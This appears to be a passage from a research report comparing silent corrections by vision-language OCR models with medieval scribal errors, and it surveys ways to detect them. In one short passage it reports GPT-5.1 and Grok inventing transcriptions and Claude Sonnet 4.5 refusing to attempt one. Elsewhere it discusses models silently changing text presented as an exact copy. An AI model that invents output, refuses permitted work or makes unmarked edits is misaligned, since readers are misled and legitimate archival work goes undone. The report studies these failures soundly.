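| Trivialisation | *ptoēthentes* ("startled") → *phobēthentes* ("frightened") | Marker: "denturist" → "dentist" | No |
| Modernisation | Old Latin wording of Paul's letters → Vulgate wording | Qwen2.5-VL: "antient" → "ancient" | For one Russian letter: OpenAI's models changed 2.3–6.1% of ѣ's to е |
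| Change of dialect | Richard the hermit's northern English → southern English | Marker: "decentring" → "decentering" | No |
| Hypercorrection | *ecclesia* → *æcclesia* | GPT-4o: я → little yus (ѧ) | Yes: archaic letters in 59% of GPT-4o's files |
| Grammatical correction | "from he who is" → "from God, he who is" | Gemini Flash 3.5: "would came" → "would come" | For this phrase only: 2 of 5 runs with a strict prompt |
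| Repair of a slip | Correctors fixed 145 nonsense readings in Wilson's sample | DeepSeek-OCR: "ayreadl" → "already" | Yes: an estimated 0–5% of scrambled English words, depending on the system |
| Filling a gap | Apellicon's guesses at the holes in Aristotle's books | Several VLMs: ordinary words for an unreadable patch of microfilm | Not for damaged patches |
| Harmonisation | Paul's account of the Last Supper moved closer to Matthew's | Qwen3-VL-4B: "health" → "keto" | Partly: up to 4% of altered words, when asked for one word at a time |
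| Repetition | An extra *tē* in *semnotēta* | Several VLMs: a row of dots continued indefinitely | Partly: as a share of failed pages |
| Different text on each run | No counterpart in a single copy | Equalify Reflow: "firehall" in one run, "firehouse" in another | Counted over five runs on one report |

### Changes that fit well

Machine changes resemble copyists' trivialisation closely enough for the harder-reading rule to work. An editor who had only two conversions of the inquiry report, one with "denturist" and one with "dentist", would follow the rule and correctly choose "denturist". The rule would also lead the editor to choose "Michaella" correctly over "Michaela". Qwen's change from "rigorously enforced" to "merely enforced" fits less well. "Merely" is the more common word, but a copyist who had understood the phrase would be unlikely to reverse its meaning.

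Modernisation also closely resembles a change that human copyists made. The ninth- and tenth-century scribes who copied Codex Claromontanus moved its Latin towards the Bible they knew, much as Qwen moved "antient" towards the modern spelling. Marker's fast mode made a similar change of dialect in the DAISY Consortium's test, turning the British spelling "decentring" into the American "decentering".

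The false archaisms in the Russian books resemble the *æ* in Domesday Book, though some may not be hypercorrections. Levchenko points out that faded ink, bleed-through and worn type can look like accents, so some of the accents that models added may be misreadings. Misreading is a less likely explanation for GPT-4o's little yuses, since stains on the paper wouldn't follow Church Slavonic grammar.

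Gemini's change of *ea* to *eam* in the court rolls is a grammatical correction, but a textual critic could also call it harmonisation to the nearby noun *sectam*.

### Harmonisation and leaked words

Royse found that harmonisation was the most common kind of corruption in the early papyri. VLMs might also harmonise often, since they take account of the text they have already written. The best-measured VLM error that might count as harmonisation is the leakage of a prominent word from elsewhere on the page, but it only partly resembles what the copyists did.

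When Lee and colleagues asked Qwen3-VL-4B to read a highlighted word, it answered "keto" instead of "health" on a page listing an audiobook about the keto diet, and "robocalls" instead of "coverage" on a news article about robocalls. A copyist who harmonises changes a passage to agree with a similar one, but "keto" doesn't look like "health" and might not fit the same sentence. The model may also have failed to find the highlight. The researchers report no count of such substitutions in full-page transcriptions, where the model doesn't have to find a highlighted word.

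Mistral OCR's misreading of "in Portapique" as "in Portuguese" is closer to the copyist's error that replaced a village with a leopard in Horace. In both cases, a familiar phrase from outside the document seems to have displaced the word on the page. Harmonisation with the rest of the report should have favoured "Portapique", which occurs there dozens of times.

### Failures with weak human counterparts

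Copyists sometimes wrote a syllable, a word or a passage twice, but they eventually noticed or moved on. A VLM can repeat the same few tokens until it reaches its output length limit. Lee and colleagues counted complete failures, including outputs with fewer than five different tokens per hundred. On English pages, these made up at most 0.2 per cent of outputs for 14 of the 15 systems and 2.4 per cent for PaddleOCR-VL-1.5. On Chinese pages, the small general-purpose model Gemma4-E2B failed 29.6 per cent of the time. Repetition was the main type of failure for both models.

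Scribes and models also differ when they can't read what is in front of them. The scribes of Claromontanus who hardly knew Greek made few copying errors, and these often weren't Greek words. Zhang and colleagues saw nearly the reverse when they gave court rolls to general-purpose models in late 2025. GPT-5.1 refused to transcribe longer cases and, when asked for only the first few lines, invented text unrelated to the manuscript. Grok 4.1 also invented a transcription, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused to attempt one. This may be partly because a scribe can draw an unfamiliar shape without knowing what it is, whereas a VLM can only output tokens from its vocabulary.

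Researchers can check a model's consistency by running it again on the same document, but they can rarely make this check for scribes, because few left two copies of the same text. Zhang and colleagues noticed that Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on the same case varied between attempts. Levchenko tested stability more systematically by giving eight models the same 20 documents every day for a week. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most stable, with a mean word accuracy of 96.2 per cent and a standard deviation of 3.6 percentage points. Claude 3.5 was the least stable, with a mean of 83.4 per cent and a standard deviation of 25.6 points.

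A spread of 25.6 points is implausibly large for daily averages over the same 20 documents, especially since no model's result moved by more than one standard deviation from one day to the next. The figure probably includes differences between easy and hard documents. A model's text can also vary between runs even if its accuracy stays the same. Gemini Flash 3.5 made few changes to the inquiry report under the strict prompt, but they differed from run to run.

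Variation between runs also depends partly on settings. Vesalainen and colleagues set both of their models to decode deterministically, which should produce the same transcription of an image every time.

### Models as Middle English scribes

McIntosh's three ways of copying a text in another dialect describe the tested systems fairly well. Tesseract, docTR and FineReader copy literatim, or letter for letter. They often misread letters, but they show little tendency to replace an unusual spelling with a usual one. Gemini-3-Flash also copied literatim on the FaithC4 pages, restoring none of the scrambled words.

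Few general-purpose VLMs convert a whole text the way some scribes converted texts into their own dialect. Equalify Reflow converted the quotation marks throughout the inquiry report but left most of the words alone. Systems trained to convert text are closer to those scribes. Zhang and colleagues' network, for example, learned to expand every abbreviation. Readers can allow for a consistent conversion if they know about it.

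Most of the VLMs produced something like a *Mischsprache*, a mixture of the source's forms and their own. Qwen 3.6 corrected "avejas" but kept "permamentes" in the Uruguayan files. The models that Levchenko tested kept most of the hard signs but lost most of the ї's. This mixture is awkward for historians of spelling because a modern form such as "ancient" could come from either the book or the model. An old form such as "antient" almost certainly comes from the book, since a modernising model is unlikely to introduce it.

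These labels describe how a system handled one task and may not apply to another. Gemini-3-Flash, for instance, corrected some of the misspelled signs in Cheng and colleagues' generated scenes. A no-correction prompt can also make a model copy more literally. Scase had a similar doubt about applying the original scheme to real scribes.

### Why TrOCR looks both literal and prone to guess

TrOCR was more literal than Qwen on eighteenth-century English books, but on the court rolls it guessed more than Zhang and colleagues' network. Both research groups used the large version of TrOCR, so much of the difference between their results probably comes from the models they compared it with.

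Zhang and colleagues' network has 19 million parameters and learned from 3,602 lines of court records, so it had little chance to learn any Latin beyond legal formulas. TrOCR has 558 million parameters, and its developers first trained it on 684 million lines of text from PDF files. Qwen2.5-VL-7B has about seven billion parameters and much broader training. Because TrOCR is between the other two in size and breadth of training, it looks more literal than Qwen but more prone to guess than the network.

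Machines therefore rely on knowledge of language to varying degrees, as scribes did depending on how much Greek, if any, they knew. Even Zhang and colleagues' network relied on it more once they added a language model based on pairs of words.

However, the two comparisons are hard to place on one scale because they used different material. The letters in eighteenth-century print are usually legible, while a reader mostly has to guess at a row of minims. TrOCR may have guessed more in the rolls partly for that reason. Gemini-3-Flash's results on FaithC4 also show that a strong language model doesn't have to override the image.

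### Limits of the analogy

A medieval scribe typically had one main dialect and a memory of the books he had read, whereas a VLM has learned from many kinds of writing, and the document or the prompt can affect which of them influences its output. Levchenko found that the types of error varied with a book's subject, and suggests that models apply different spelling standards to different genres. The phrase "Old Russian" in her prompts may also have affected which standards the models applied. The errors a model makes on sermons could therefore be a poor guide to how it copies a novel.

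Most of the classes describe only what happened to the text, so they can apply to models even though copyists had motives and models may have none. Hypercorrection is an exception, because its usual definition includes a mistaken belief about the proper form, and for a model we can observe only the resulting pattern. Scribes' motives also have to be inferred from the copies, and scholars often can't tell whether a scribe changed a word on purpose. Causes are easier to investigate in models, since researchers can misspell a word, hide its surroundings or run the page again.

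Textual critics usually compare copies to find out what the author wrote, whereas a diplomatic transcription has to match the page. A critic would reject "theme" in "enable theme to provide" as a slip, and would probably be right about what the inquiry's writers intended. But a diplomatic transcription should keep "theme", because that is the word on the page. The harder-reading rule usually isn't applied to nonsense, and that exception can therefore lead to the wrong choice when the rule is used on machine copies.

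Finally, a scribe's copy often outlived its source, whereas a scanned page usually survives, so a reader can check the transcription against it. This makes machine errors much less serious in principle, but nobody is going to check three million pages of the Berrutti Archive by eye, and many braille readers can't check the print at all. Errors can also pass from one machine copy to the next. When Gemini corrected the court rolls, it had only the network's transcription to work from, whereas a medieval corrector could compare a copy with its source if the source was still available.

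### Philo-L1: copying errors as rules

In *Philo-L1*, Ferrara (2026) turned part of the textual critics' classification into rules that a program can apply. Philo-L1 is a language model with about 297 million parameters that proposes corrections to Latin texts without using an image of the manuscript. To train it, Ferrara wrote programs that damage correct Latin sentences in the ways copyists did, and the model learned to reverse the damage.

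The method treats copying as the transmission of a signal through a noisy channel:

Y = f(X, N)

Here X is the author's text, N is the set of errors, f is the process of corruption and Y is the text that survives. The model learns a function g that makes g(Y) as close as possible to X. This can work only if Y still contains some information about X, such as a few of the original letters.

The nine classes of error are:

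- misread letters
- spellings that follow pronunciation
- wrong division between words
- reversed order of words, syllables or certain letters
- echoes, in which a prefix or ending changes to match another word in the sentence
- eye-skip
- additions that a copyist inserted along with the "signal word" marking their place
- letters, syllables or short words written once instead of twice
- letters, syllables or short words written twice instead of once

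Ferrara divided these into 200 subtypes and applied them to Latin texts from the Perseus Digital Library, an online collection of classical works. This produced about 5.3 million pairs of damaged and correct sentences. Philo-L1 restored 74 per cent of the test sentences exactly. Its results ranged from 70.1 per cent for eye-skip, where it had to supply missing text of unknown length, to 76.6 per cent for letters or words written once instead of twice.

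The paper also gives one example from a real manuscript. In a line of Virgil's *Georgics* about a storm, one copy has the meaningless *greber* instead of *creber* ("frequent"), because c and g look similar in uncial script. Philo-L1 restored *creber*. An older model, Latin BERT, replaces the faulty word with a blank and predicts what belongs there, so it can't use the five letters that *greber* shares with the original.

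On errors that both models could attempt, Philo-L1 was right 78 per cent of the time and Latin BERT 0.5 per cent. Latin BERT had scored 33.1 per cent in earlier work on emendation, so this test probably suited it badly. Philo-L1 also had an advantage because it was trained on errors from the same programs that produced the test.

The 74 per cent figure doesn't show how Philo-L1 would perform on real manuscripts, whose errors can be more complex. Every test pair contains an error, so the figure also doesn't show how often the model would change a sentence that was already correct. This matters to an editor because such changes would themselves be silent corrections.

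Philo-L1 covers nine of the 16 classes that Ferrara recognises, and nearly all nine are slips. The echo class resembles harmonisation on a small scale, but trivialisation, modernisation and hypercorrection are missing. These are harder to simulate because, while a program can swap c for g by rule, trivialising a sentence requires information about which words copyists found difficult.

Silent corrections would also be hard for a model of this type to reverse. *Greber* is visibly wrong and keeps most of the original word, whereas "Gentleman of the Britains" is made of ordinary words and keeps very little of "Groans".

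### Newer models

The tests in the five cases cover models up to about mid-2026, such as Gemini Flash 3.5 and Qwen 3.6, so the rates in the table may not hold for newer models. Some earlier upgrades brought large improvements. In Lee and colleagues' test, scrambling added 0.97 percentage points to the English word error rate of Gemini-2.5-Flash but only 0.13 to that of Gemini-3-Flash.

The *BHL OCR Leaderboard* compares models on 2,165 pages from six natural-history books of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, which experts had transcribed well before today's models existed. It reports repetition loops and errors on nearly empty pages separately, which helps distinguish inventions from ordinary misreadings. It also gives two character error rates, a diplomatic one that counts a modern s in place of a long s as an error and a reading one that doesn't. The difference between the two wouldn't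 reveal a change from "antient" to "ancient", because that counts as an error in both.

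## Why models correct, and what faithfulness requires

At least three things could explain why Gemini changed "theme" to "them". The model may not have detected the final e. It may have detected the e but written "them" anyway, because its prior strongly favored "enable them to". Or training may have taught it that people who ask for the text of a page want it without the misprints.

### What each explanation predicts

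Bayes' rule covers poor vision and a strong prior. With poor vision, the image fits "theme" and "them" about equally well. With a strong prior, the image favours "theme", but not by enough. A preference for clean text requires an extra term, because a model could be certain that the page has "theme" and still write "them". One way to represent this is to suppose that the model writes the text t with the highest expected score:

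score(t) = Σₛ P(s | image) × U(t, s)

Here s stands for each text the page might contain, and U(t, s) is how strongly training rewarded writing t when the page contained s. If training rewarded only exact copies, U is 1 when t and s match and 0 otherwise, so the model writes the most probable reading. If training rewarded tidy text, U(them, theme) can be larger than U(theme, theme), and the model then writes "them" however clear the print is. A real network doesn't calculate these terms separately, but the formula helps show how the explanations differ.

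| Explanation | If the letters are clearer | If the surrounding words are hidden | If the prompt demands an exact copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor vision | Fewer corrections | The errors are less often the expected word | Little change |
| Strong prior | Fewer corrections | Fewer corrections | Fewer corrections |
| Preference for clean text | No change | No change, if the word alone shows what the writer meant | No corrections, if the model follows the prompt |

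Poor vision is a good explanation for errors on the Russian ї, which differs from і by one small dot. It doesn't explain errors on the scrambled words in FaithC4 well, since most of the models copied random letters of the same size more accurately. It also can't explain why Qwen3-VL-8B read a sign saying "uher" as "usher", because the model had already written "uher" in its reasoning.

Lee and colleagues found extra attention to scrambled words in Qwen3-VL-4B, but this doesn't decide between the explanations, because the extra attention may have gone mainly to words the model copied correctly.

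Prompts that forbid correction reduce it but don't eliminate it, both in FaithC4 and in the DAISY Consortium's test. This is consistent with a preference for clean text, since models don't follow instructions perfectly. A strong prior would also produce this result. In the earlier example, the context made "them" 10,000 times more likely than "theme", which outweighed an image that fitted "theme" 1,000 times better. A warning that the document contains misprints makes odd words less surprising. If it cuts the 10,000 to 1,000, the two readings become equally probable, and a model that samples its tokens will write each about half the time. If it cuts the figure to 100, "theme" has a probability of 91 per cent, and "them" will still appear occasionally.

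A general policy of tidying text should also produce consistent results, yet Qwen 3.6 corrected "avejas" and kept "permamentes" in the Uruguayan files. A strong prior would produce some inconsistency, because the outcome would depend on the odds for each word. But nobody has measured those odds for these two words, and "permamentes" looks easier to correct.

Models make some changes that no reader wants, such as replacing "denturist" with "dentist" or the name of a village with "Portuguese". A preference for clean text can't be the main reason for these changes.

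Training can still create a preference for clean text, for example when a model learns from transcriptions with expanded abbreviations or modernised spelling. Training can also reduce correction, as it did for Qwen3.5-2B on CHAOS-Bench, but that result doesn't show whether training weakened the prior or the preference, or both.

### Attending to the right place and answering wrongly

Researchers have found a similar gap between what VLMs attend to and what they write when answering questions about images. *Seeing but Not Believing* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) measured how much attention each layer of several models gave to the part of an image that people had marked as containing the answer. Early layers attended mostly to the words of the question. Deeper layers concentrated on small parts of the image, usually the right ones, even when the model's answer was wrong.

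The researchers then tried to make better use of this attention. They took it from the layers that located the evidence best, smoothed it into a map with a value e between 0 and 1 per pixel, and multiplied each pixel's brightness by 0.5 + 0.5e. Parts of the picture that had received little attention lost up to half their brightness. The model then answered the question from the altered picture.

Across eight models and four sets of questions about documents, receipts, infographics and photographed text, the share of exactly correct answers rose by an average of 5.67 percentage points. Gains for individual models ranged from 3.6 to 11.1 points. Simply telling the models to attend to the visual evidence changed the score by about 0.1 points on average.

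Liu and colleagues discuss two reasons for the wrong answers. A VLM usually combines a large language model with a much smaller vision encoder, so familiar associations between words can outweigh the image. In one example, a model connected "Logitech" with "nano receiver", probably because the two often occur together in its training text. A VLM may also underuse an image, as language models overlook facts in a long document, especially a mostly irrelevant one.

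The experiment is less conclusive than its title suggests. The researchers had technical trouble extracting attention from four of the eight models, the LLaVA and InternVL ones, so they used Qwen2.5-VL's attention instead. The gains for those four show that pointing a model to the right region helps, but not that the model had already found it. The main result doesn't depend on this substitution, because the four Qwen and Gemma models gained 4.6 to 6.5 points without it.

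A greater difficulty is that a model can attend to a word without reading it accurately. It could attend to "theme" and still miss the last letter, and darkening the rest of the page might make that letter easier to detect. The results count against the idea that models go wrong because they attend to the wrong part of the image, but they don't show whether the models detect the details of the right part.

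### Five-legged dogs and four-striped shoes

In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) altered pictures of familiar things so that the images conflicted with prior knowledge, for example by adding a fifth leg to a dog or a fourth stripe to the Adidas logo. They then asked neutral questions such as "How many legs does this animal have?" The set has 1,392 images, which people checked to remove poor or debatable ones.

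The five models were Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, o4-mini, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, all since superseded. They answered every question about the unaltered pictures correctly. On the altered ones, their average accuracy was 17.05 per cent, and 1.01 per cent for birds with a third leg. In 75.70 per cent of cases they gave the answer that would have been right for the ordinary object, which accounts for roughly nine out of ten wrong answers.

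The perfect score on the unaltered pictures is weaker evidence of good vision than it seems, because a model can answer that a dog has four legs without counting them. The models may count badly and rely on memory whenever they can. If so, poor vision would be part of the reason they give the expected answer for the altered pictures.

Other tests in the study are more informative because they left the altered object as it was. Writing the brand's name on the picture reduced accuracy by two to six points, while hiding the background raised it by 21 points. Similarly, GPT-5.2 corrected a misspelled sign less often when the scene around it was greyed out. Both changes in accuracy are easier to explain by the models' expectations than by poor vision, although a plain background may also make the object easier to see. Image resolution made little difference.

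Expectations can also come from the image itself. Vo and colleagues drew grids in which the number of marks per cell followed a regular pattern, except in one cell. For that cell, the models often gave the number that would have continued the pattern. The researchers had invented the grids, so the models had no outside knowledge of them. This is closer than the fifth-leg case to what a copyist does when harmonising a passage with its surroundings.

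*CounterCount* (2026) continues this work with a larger set of image pairs featuring unusual numbers of parts such as ears or wheels. It also marks the altered region in each image, which should help researchers tell whether a model failed to find the evidence or failed to use it.

Counting legs isn't transcription, so the rates from leg-counting tests can't be applied to it. On FaithC4, even the worst models restored only about one scrambled word in 20. Across the studies, the models' answers change when researchers change the surroundings but leave the object or word alone. This suggests that a strong prior is the most common cause of silent correction in legible text, and that poor vision makes it worse where the difference on the page is small. A preference for clean text probably contributes too, but no test has isolated it so far.

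### Faithful to the page, the instruction or the author

A transcription can be faithful to the page, to the instruction or to the author's intention, and these can require different words. The Canadian report prints "theme" where its writers almost certainly meant "them". Which word follows the instruction depends on the request, and "Extract all the text" doesn't clearly ask for either.

Instructions can also require a model to depart from the page. The DAISY Consortium's strict prompt required Gemini to rejoin words that the printer had hyphenated at the end of a line, so transcribing "estab-lished" as printed would have violated the prompt.

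A model can follow the wording of an instruction and still defeat its purpose. When Gemini changed the clerk's *ea* to *eam* in the court roll, it arguably complied with the prompt's wording, but its transcription was faithful neither to the parchment nor to what the researchers wanted.

Writing "dentist" where the source says "denturist" is an error by every standard. Arguments about what a faithful copy should contain apply only to changes like "them", which someone might reasonably want.

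### The dispute among editors

Editors have argued about the same choice for more than a century. W. W. Greg, whose distinction between substantives and accidentals underlies Driscoll's scale, wanted to recover what the author intended. In *The Rationale of Copy-Text* (1950), he advised editors of early printed books to follow the earliest edition for accidentals, such as spelling and punctuation, because later printers changed these freely. For substantives, the words themselves, he said editors should use judgement and could adopt a later edition's reading if the change was probably the author's.

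An editor following Greg's rule would correct "theme" and keep "antient". The author's intention, at least as Greg understood it, therefore can't justify a model changing "antient" to "ancient".

G. Thomas Tanselle, an American bibliographer who developed Greg's approach, distinguished the text of a document from the text of a work. A printed copy of a novel is a document and may reproduce the novel inaccurately, so an editor who wants the novel can't rely on the copy alone. But in *The Editing of Historical Documents* (1978), Tanselle criticised editors who silently regularised letters and journals, where the writer's slips and odd spellings are part of the evidence. The typed reports in the Berrutti Archive are much more like letters and journals than like a novel.

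Joseph Bédier, a French medievalist, came to distrust reconstruction altogether. Editors of medieval works commonly drew family trees of the manuscripts to decide between readings. If a tree has three main branches, the editor can follow the reading that two of them share, but if it has two and they disagree, the editor must choose. In 1928 Bédier reported that 105 of the 110 trees he had examined had exactly two main branches. He suspected that editors, without realising it, were drawing trees in ways that kept them free to choose. He preferred to print one good manuscript and correct it as little as possible.

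Bernard Cerquiglini went further in *Éloge de la variante* ("In Praise of the Variant", 1989). He argued that medieval works in French had no single correct text, because writing before print normally varied from copy to copy. An edition that prints one version and reduces the others to notes misrepresents this variation.

Cerquiglini valued variants as evidence of the people who produced them. By his argument, a model's version could count as one more variant for someone studying how models write, but it would not help someone studying how Uruguayan typists wrote in the 1970s.

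The two sides disagree about whether "theme" belongs in the main text, but much less about disclosure. Scholarly editors who emend for the author's sake normally list their emendations, and those who follow a single manuscript normally list the few readings they reject. A silent correction in an otherwise exact copy follows neither practice.

### The case for correcting by default

Most people who convert a document want to read it, search it or get a summary, and a misprint only makes that harder. A listener who hears a screen reader say "enable theme to provide" may wonder what they missed. Whoever wrote the report presumably didn't want the misprint either.

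A stronger argument for correction is that it can make even an exact copy more accurate, because a word that looks wrong may be the model's own misreading. Suppose, with invented figures, that a 10,000-word document has one misprint and a model misreads ten other words. Ten of the 11 odd forms are misreadings, so replacing all 11 with the likeliest word would usually bring the copy closer to the page. This is why a language model improved the transcriptions of the court rolls. Removing a model's bias toward likely words altogether would preserve the misprints but bring back many of the misreadings.

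The argument is weaker for clean print, where misreadings are rare, and for old spelling or hurried typing, where odd forms are common. If a 10,000-word document has 100 unusual forms and the model misreads ten other words, always choosing the expected word would damage 100 words and repair ten.

Even where correction is right on average, leaving it unmarked deprives the reader of the choice between the original and the correction. If the page has "theme" and the reader receives only "them", they can't recover the original without the page and have no reason to check it. Transcribing "theme" with a note suggesting "them" would let the reader use either. The Newton Project produces both an exact and a normalised text from one file, but nobody could produce the exact text from the normalised one.

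Faithful transcription and silent correction also cause problems for different people. A casual reader who gets a misprint loses a second or two, but a relative searching the Uruguayan files may never find the page if the model has "corrected" the name.

A plain-text copy full of notes about corrections is tiresome to read and can break software that expects only the text. A short list of changes at the end, or in a separate file, would avoid most of this. The harder problem is that a model can list only the changes for which it has some usable record. If it replaced "theme" to produce clean text, an instruction to report corrections might be enough. If it never detected the final e, it has no correction to report. If a strong prior caused the replacement, it is unclear whether the instruction would work, because the early layers may contain information about the printed letters that has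 no effect on what the model writes about its own work.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

Both companies publish documents describing how their models should behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, which announced the version of 29 October 2026, says that models need to understand people's intentions as well as interpret their specific instructions. It also says they should use good judgement where the instructions don't cover a situation.

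That could support changing "theme" to "them", but the Model Spec also limits such inferences. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage in which OpenAI criticises models that follow instructions "only literally", then warns that a model which "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" substitutes its own judgement for the person's. The model may raise a consideration the user has overlooked, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of what the user would eventually decide as a decision already made. According to Mowshowitz, the new text also advises the model to cover several interpretations of an ambiguous request if it can, and to ask for clarification when needed.

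For a misprint, this advice favours copying "theme" and noting that "them" was probably meant. It would be absurd for the model to ask about every misprint in a 317-page report, but it could reasonably ask once whether the user wants an exact copy. The honesty principle supports the same approach. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises it as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about, which includes any edits it makes.

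The case is easier when the request is explicit. OpenAI explained in March 2026 that it wants models to follow the applicable instructions even when some people might disagree with the result. A developer who asks for a character-for-character copy should therefore get "theme", even if it looks wrong. But the Model Spec describes intended behaviour, and Cornelißen (2026) points out in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* that OpenAI acknowledges its production models "do not yet fully reflect" it.

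Under Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Claude should interpret requests neither too literally nor too liberally. In one example, a user who wants help with the flow of an essay probably doesn't want the content changed. In another, which is closer to the case of a misprint, Claude notices other bugs while fixing the one it was asked to fix, and should point them out but not necessarily fix them. Claude should also avoid creating false impressions, including through misleading implication. An unmarked correction in text presented as an exact copy creates a false impression.

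Mowshowitz describes the Model Spec as a set of principles and rules of action, and the constitution as more concerned with character and virtue. But for transcription, both favour an exact copy when the user has asked for one, and both make silent editing hard to defend when the user could mistake the result for an exact copy. Neither makes clear how much a model should tidy a page when the user says only "convert this PDF", since that request could come from a reader who wants an easy-to-read text or an archivist who wants a diplomatic transcription.

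Stated rules also can't by themselves correct a misreading. The October 2025 Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) distinguished pursuing the wrong goal, for example because the model has misunderstood the task, from "execution errors", in which the model understands the task but carries it out badly. A preference for clean text would be a misunderstanding of the task if the user wanted an exact copy. Poor vision and a strong prior would produce execution errors. The 2026 version combines the two categories under failures originating with the model, though Mowshowitz would have kept them separate. The older distinction is useful for silent corrections because clearer instructions can fix a misunderstanding, while execution errors call for better vision or different training.

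None of these causes involves an intention to deceive. A false copy can mislead its reader, but deception in the ordinary sense requires an attempt to mislead, and a wrong word alone isn't evidence of one. Even Qwen3-VL-8B's answer of "usher" is far from sufficient evidence of deception. Its written reasoning described "uher" as a doubtful reading, which suggests that the model misjudged the sign rather than tried to hide what was on it. None of the five cases contains better evidence, such as reasoning in which a model acknowledged that the user wanted the exact letters, recognised that it was changing them and chose to conceal the change.

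## How to detect silent corrections

The usual way to check a long transcription is to compare a random sample of it with the page. Sampling measures common errors well, but it rarely finds silent corrections in clean print. With its first prompt, Gemini changed four words in about 70,000 of the Canadian report. If an editor checks 1,000 words at random, the chance that the sample contains at least one of the four is

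1 − (1 − 1,000/70,000)⁴ ≈ 6%

For a 95 per cent chance, the editor would have to check about 37,000 words, more than half the text. Even if a sample of 1,000 words contains no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as 0.3 per cent, or about 200 changed words in the report.

Testers can find silent corrections more efficiently by giving the model text with errors at known positions, or by checking only the places in a document where a change is most likely.

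### Planting errors

An archive can adapt Lee and colleagues' FaithC4 test by adding misspellings to text like that in its collection and counting how many the model corrects.

If the model restores none of n planted words, the highest restoration rate r that is still plausible at 95 per cent confidence is given by

(1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05

For 300 words, r is just under 1 per cent, and dividing 3 by n gives nearly the same answer. This is a share of the odd forms, not of all words, so a rate of 1 per cent would mean 50 silent corrections in an archive with 5,000 unusual spellings. A test with 300 words can also miss a real tendency to correct. Qwen3.5-4B restored an estimated 0.8 per cent of the scrambled words in FaithC4, and a model with that rate would restore none of 300 about 9 per cent of the time.

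The result of a planted-error test applies only to errors like the ones planted. When Karamolegkou and colleagues changed only the word order on pages of Ancient Greek and Arabic, the median character error rates of five VLMs rose by less than two percentage points. When they altered the letters as heavily as their test allowed, the rates rose by 13 to 42 points in Greek and 11 to 26 in Arabic, compared with 3 to 6 points for two traditional OCR programs. A tester who had planted only reordered words would have concluded that the VLMs copied almost as faithfully as traditional OCR.

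They also point out that the extra errors could come from difficulty with unfamiliar strings of letters as well as from repair. The tester should therefore count the words that the model restored rather than rely on the total error rate. Even a well-designed test measures only how often a model corrects, so an editor still has to find the corrections in the real documents.

### Running the model again

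Two transcriptions by the same model cost little, and a program can list every place where they differ. If a model makes a certain change with probability p in each run, the chance that k runs will not all agree is

1 − pᵏ − (1 − p)ᵏ

Comparing repeated runs can reveal changes that a model makes only some of the time, but it usually misses those the model makes almost every time. Gemini changed "came" to "come" in two of five runs with the strict prompt. If the probability of a change in each run is 0.4, five runs will disagree 91 per cent of the time, but if it is 0.98, they will disagree only about 10 per cent of the time. Comparing runs would not have revealed the rewrites that Marker made in every run of the DAISY Consortium's test.

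If the software always picks the most probable token, repeated runs on the same image produce the same text, so comparing them doesn't help. *Geometric Risk Control for Vision-Language Model OCR* (2026) proposes giving the model slightly altered views of the image instead. The system accepts the transcription if the readings agree closely enough and withholds it otherwise. This should expose changes that depend on a faint stroke, but it is less likely to expose a change that the context favours so strongly that the model makes it in every view.

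### Where different models disagree

When two models read a word differently, at least one must be wrong. In *When Models Disagree...Transcription Accuracy Improves Significantly* (2026), the historian Mark Humphries tested how many errors these disagreements reveal, using 10,060 words of English records from the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries (about 50 handwritten pages). Gemini 3 Pro produced the main transcription. Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7 transcribed the same images, and Humphries flagged every place where either differed from the main text.

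The main transcription had 139 errors, not counting capitals and punctuation. The 374 flags, about seven a page, marked 106 of these errors, or 76 per cent. The other 268 flags were false alarms, but a person with the image and the transcriptions side by side can settle each one in a few seconds. Someone who checked all the flags would look at about 4 per cent of the text and reduce the word error rate to 0.33 per cent.

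In the remaining 33 errors, all three models gave the same wrong reading. About a third were modernised or corrected spellings, such as "Moose" where the writer had put "Mooss". Another third were mostly page numbers and damaged words. The rest included three misread dates and numbers. Humphries thought none of the 33 would change the meaning of a document, but a wrong date could matter to some readers.

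The 76 per cent figure covers errors of every kind. Humphries doesn't say how many of the 106 errors he caught were modernised spellings, so the proportion of silent corrections the method finds is unknown. It could be much lower, since models are most likely to share errors that standardise spelling.

Capitals and punctuation also matter for a diplomatic transcription. When Humphries included them in the word error rate, the rate fell only from 4.42 to 3.53 per cent.

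Humphries had earlier tried a simpler method, giving one model's transcription and the images to another model and asking for corrections. This worked with older models such as GPT-4o, which fixed obvious errors and left most of the text alone. Recent models tend to introduce about as many errors as they remove, because there are fewer errors to find and a corrector that is no more accurate than the first model has little to add. In his later method, the models only flag doubtful places and a person decides.

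*Consensus Entropy* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) replaces the person with other models. Several VLMs transcribe an image, and a program measures how similar their outputs are. The system accepts the combined text if the outputs are similar enough, and otherwise sends the image to a stronger VLM. This is practical for millions of pages, but the system would accept a silent correction such as "them" if all the models made it, and the stronger model might make it too.

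### Shared errors and common sources

Textual critics treat shared errors as evidence of a common source. If two manuscripts have the same odd omission, both probably descend from a copy that already had it. An editor then counts the two as one witness for that passage, because the second adds no independent evidence.

Textual critics give less weight to changes that any scribe might make. Two scribes who never saw each other's work could both replace a rare verb with the same common one, so their agreement doesn't show that they copied the same manuscript or that the common verb is original.

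Agreement between models is weak evidence that a transcription is faithful. Gemini, Marker, Mistral OCR and Equalify Reflow all changed "theme" to "them" in the Canadian report. They didn't copy the change from each other, but their training texts must overlap a great deal, so their outputs are closer to one independent reading than to four.

Comparing transcriptions from several models reveals a silent correction only if at least one model keeps the original spelling. Suppose each of three models silently corrects 10 per cent of the odd spellings in an archive. If their errors were independent, all three would correct the same spelling only about once in a thousand. If all three correct the same 10 per cent, comparing them will find none of the corrections, even though each model's individual score is the same in both cases.

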